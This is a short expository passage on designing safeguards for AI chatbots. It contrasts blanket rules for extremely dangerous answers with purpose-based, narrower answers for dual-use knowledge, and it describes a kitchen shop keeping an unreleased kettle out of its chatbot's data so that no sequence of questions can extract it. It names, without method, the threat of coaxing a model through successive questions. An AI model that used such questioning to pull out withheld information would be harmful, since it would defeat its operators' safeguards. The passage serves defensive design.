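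A sensible defence would vary with the subject. For a small set of extremely dangerous answers, the company can apply one rule to everybody and focus on reading answers in context. For knowledge with many good uses, it needs some estimate of the user's purpose, but it can use that estimate to choose between a full answer and a narrower one before it considers refusing. Training the model reduces the number of harmful answers that reach either check.

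The kitchen shop can also remove the spring kettle and its filter from the chatbot's data until the launch. This needs no detector, and no sequence of questions will then get the chatbot to reveal them. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do the same with chemistry, because too many harmless answers depend on it.
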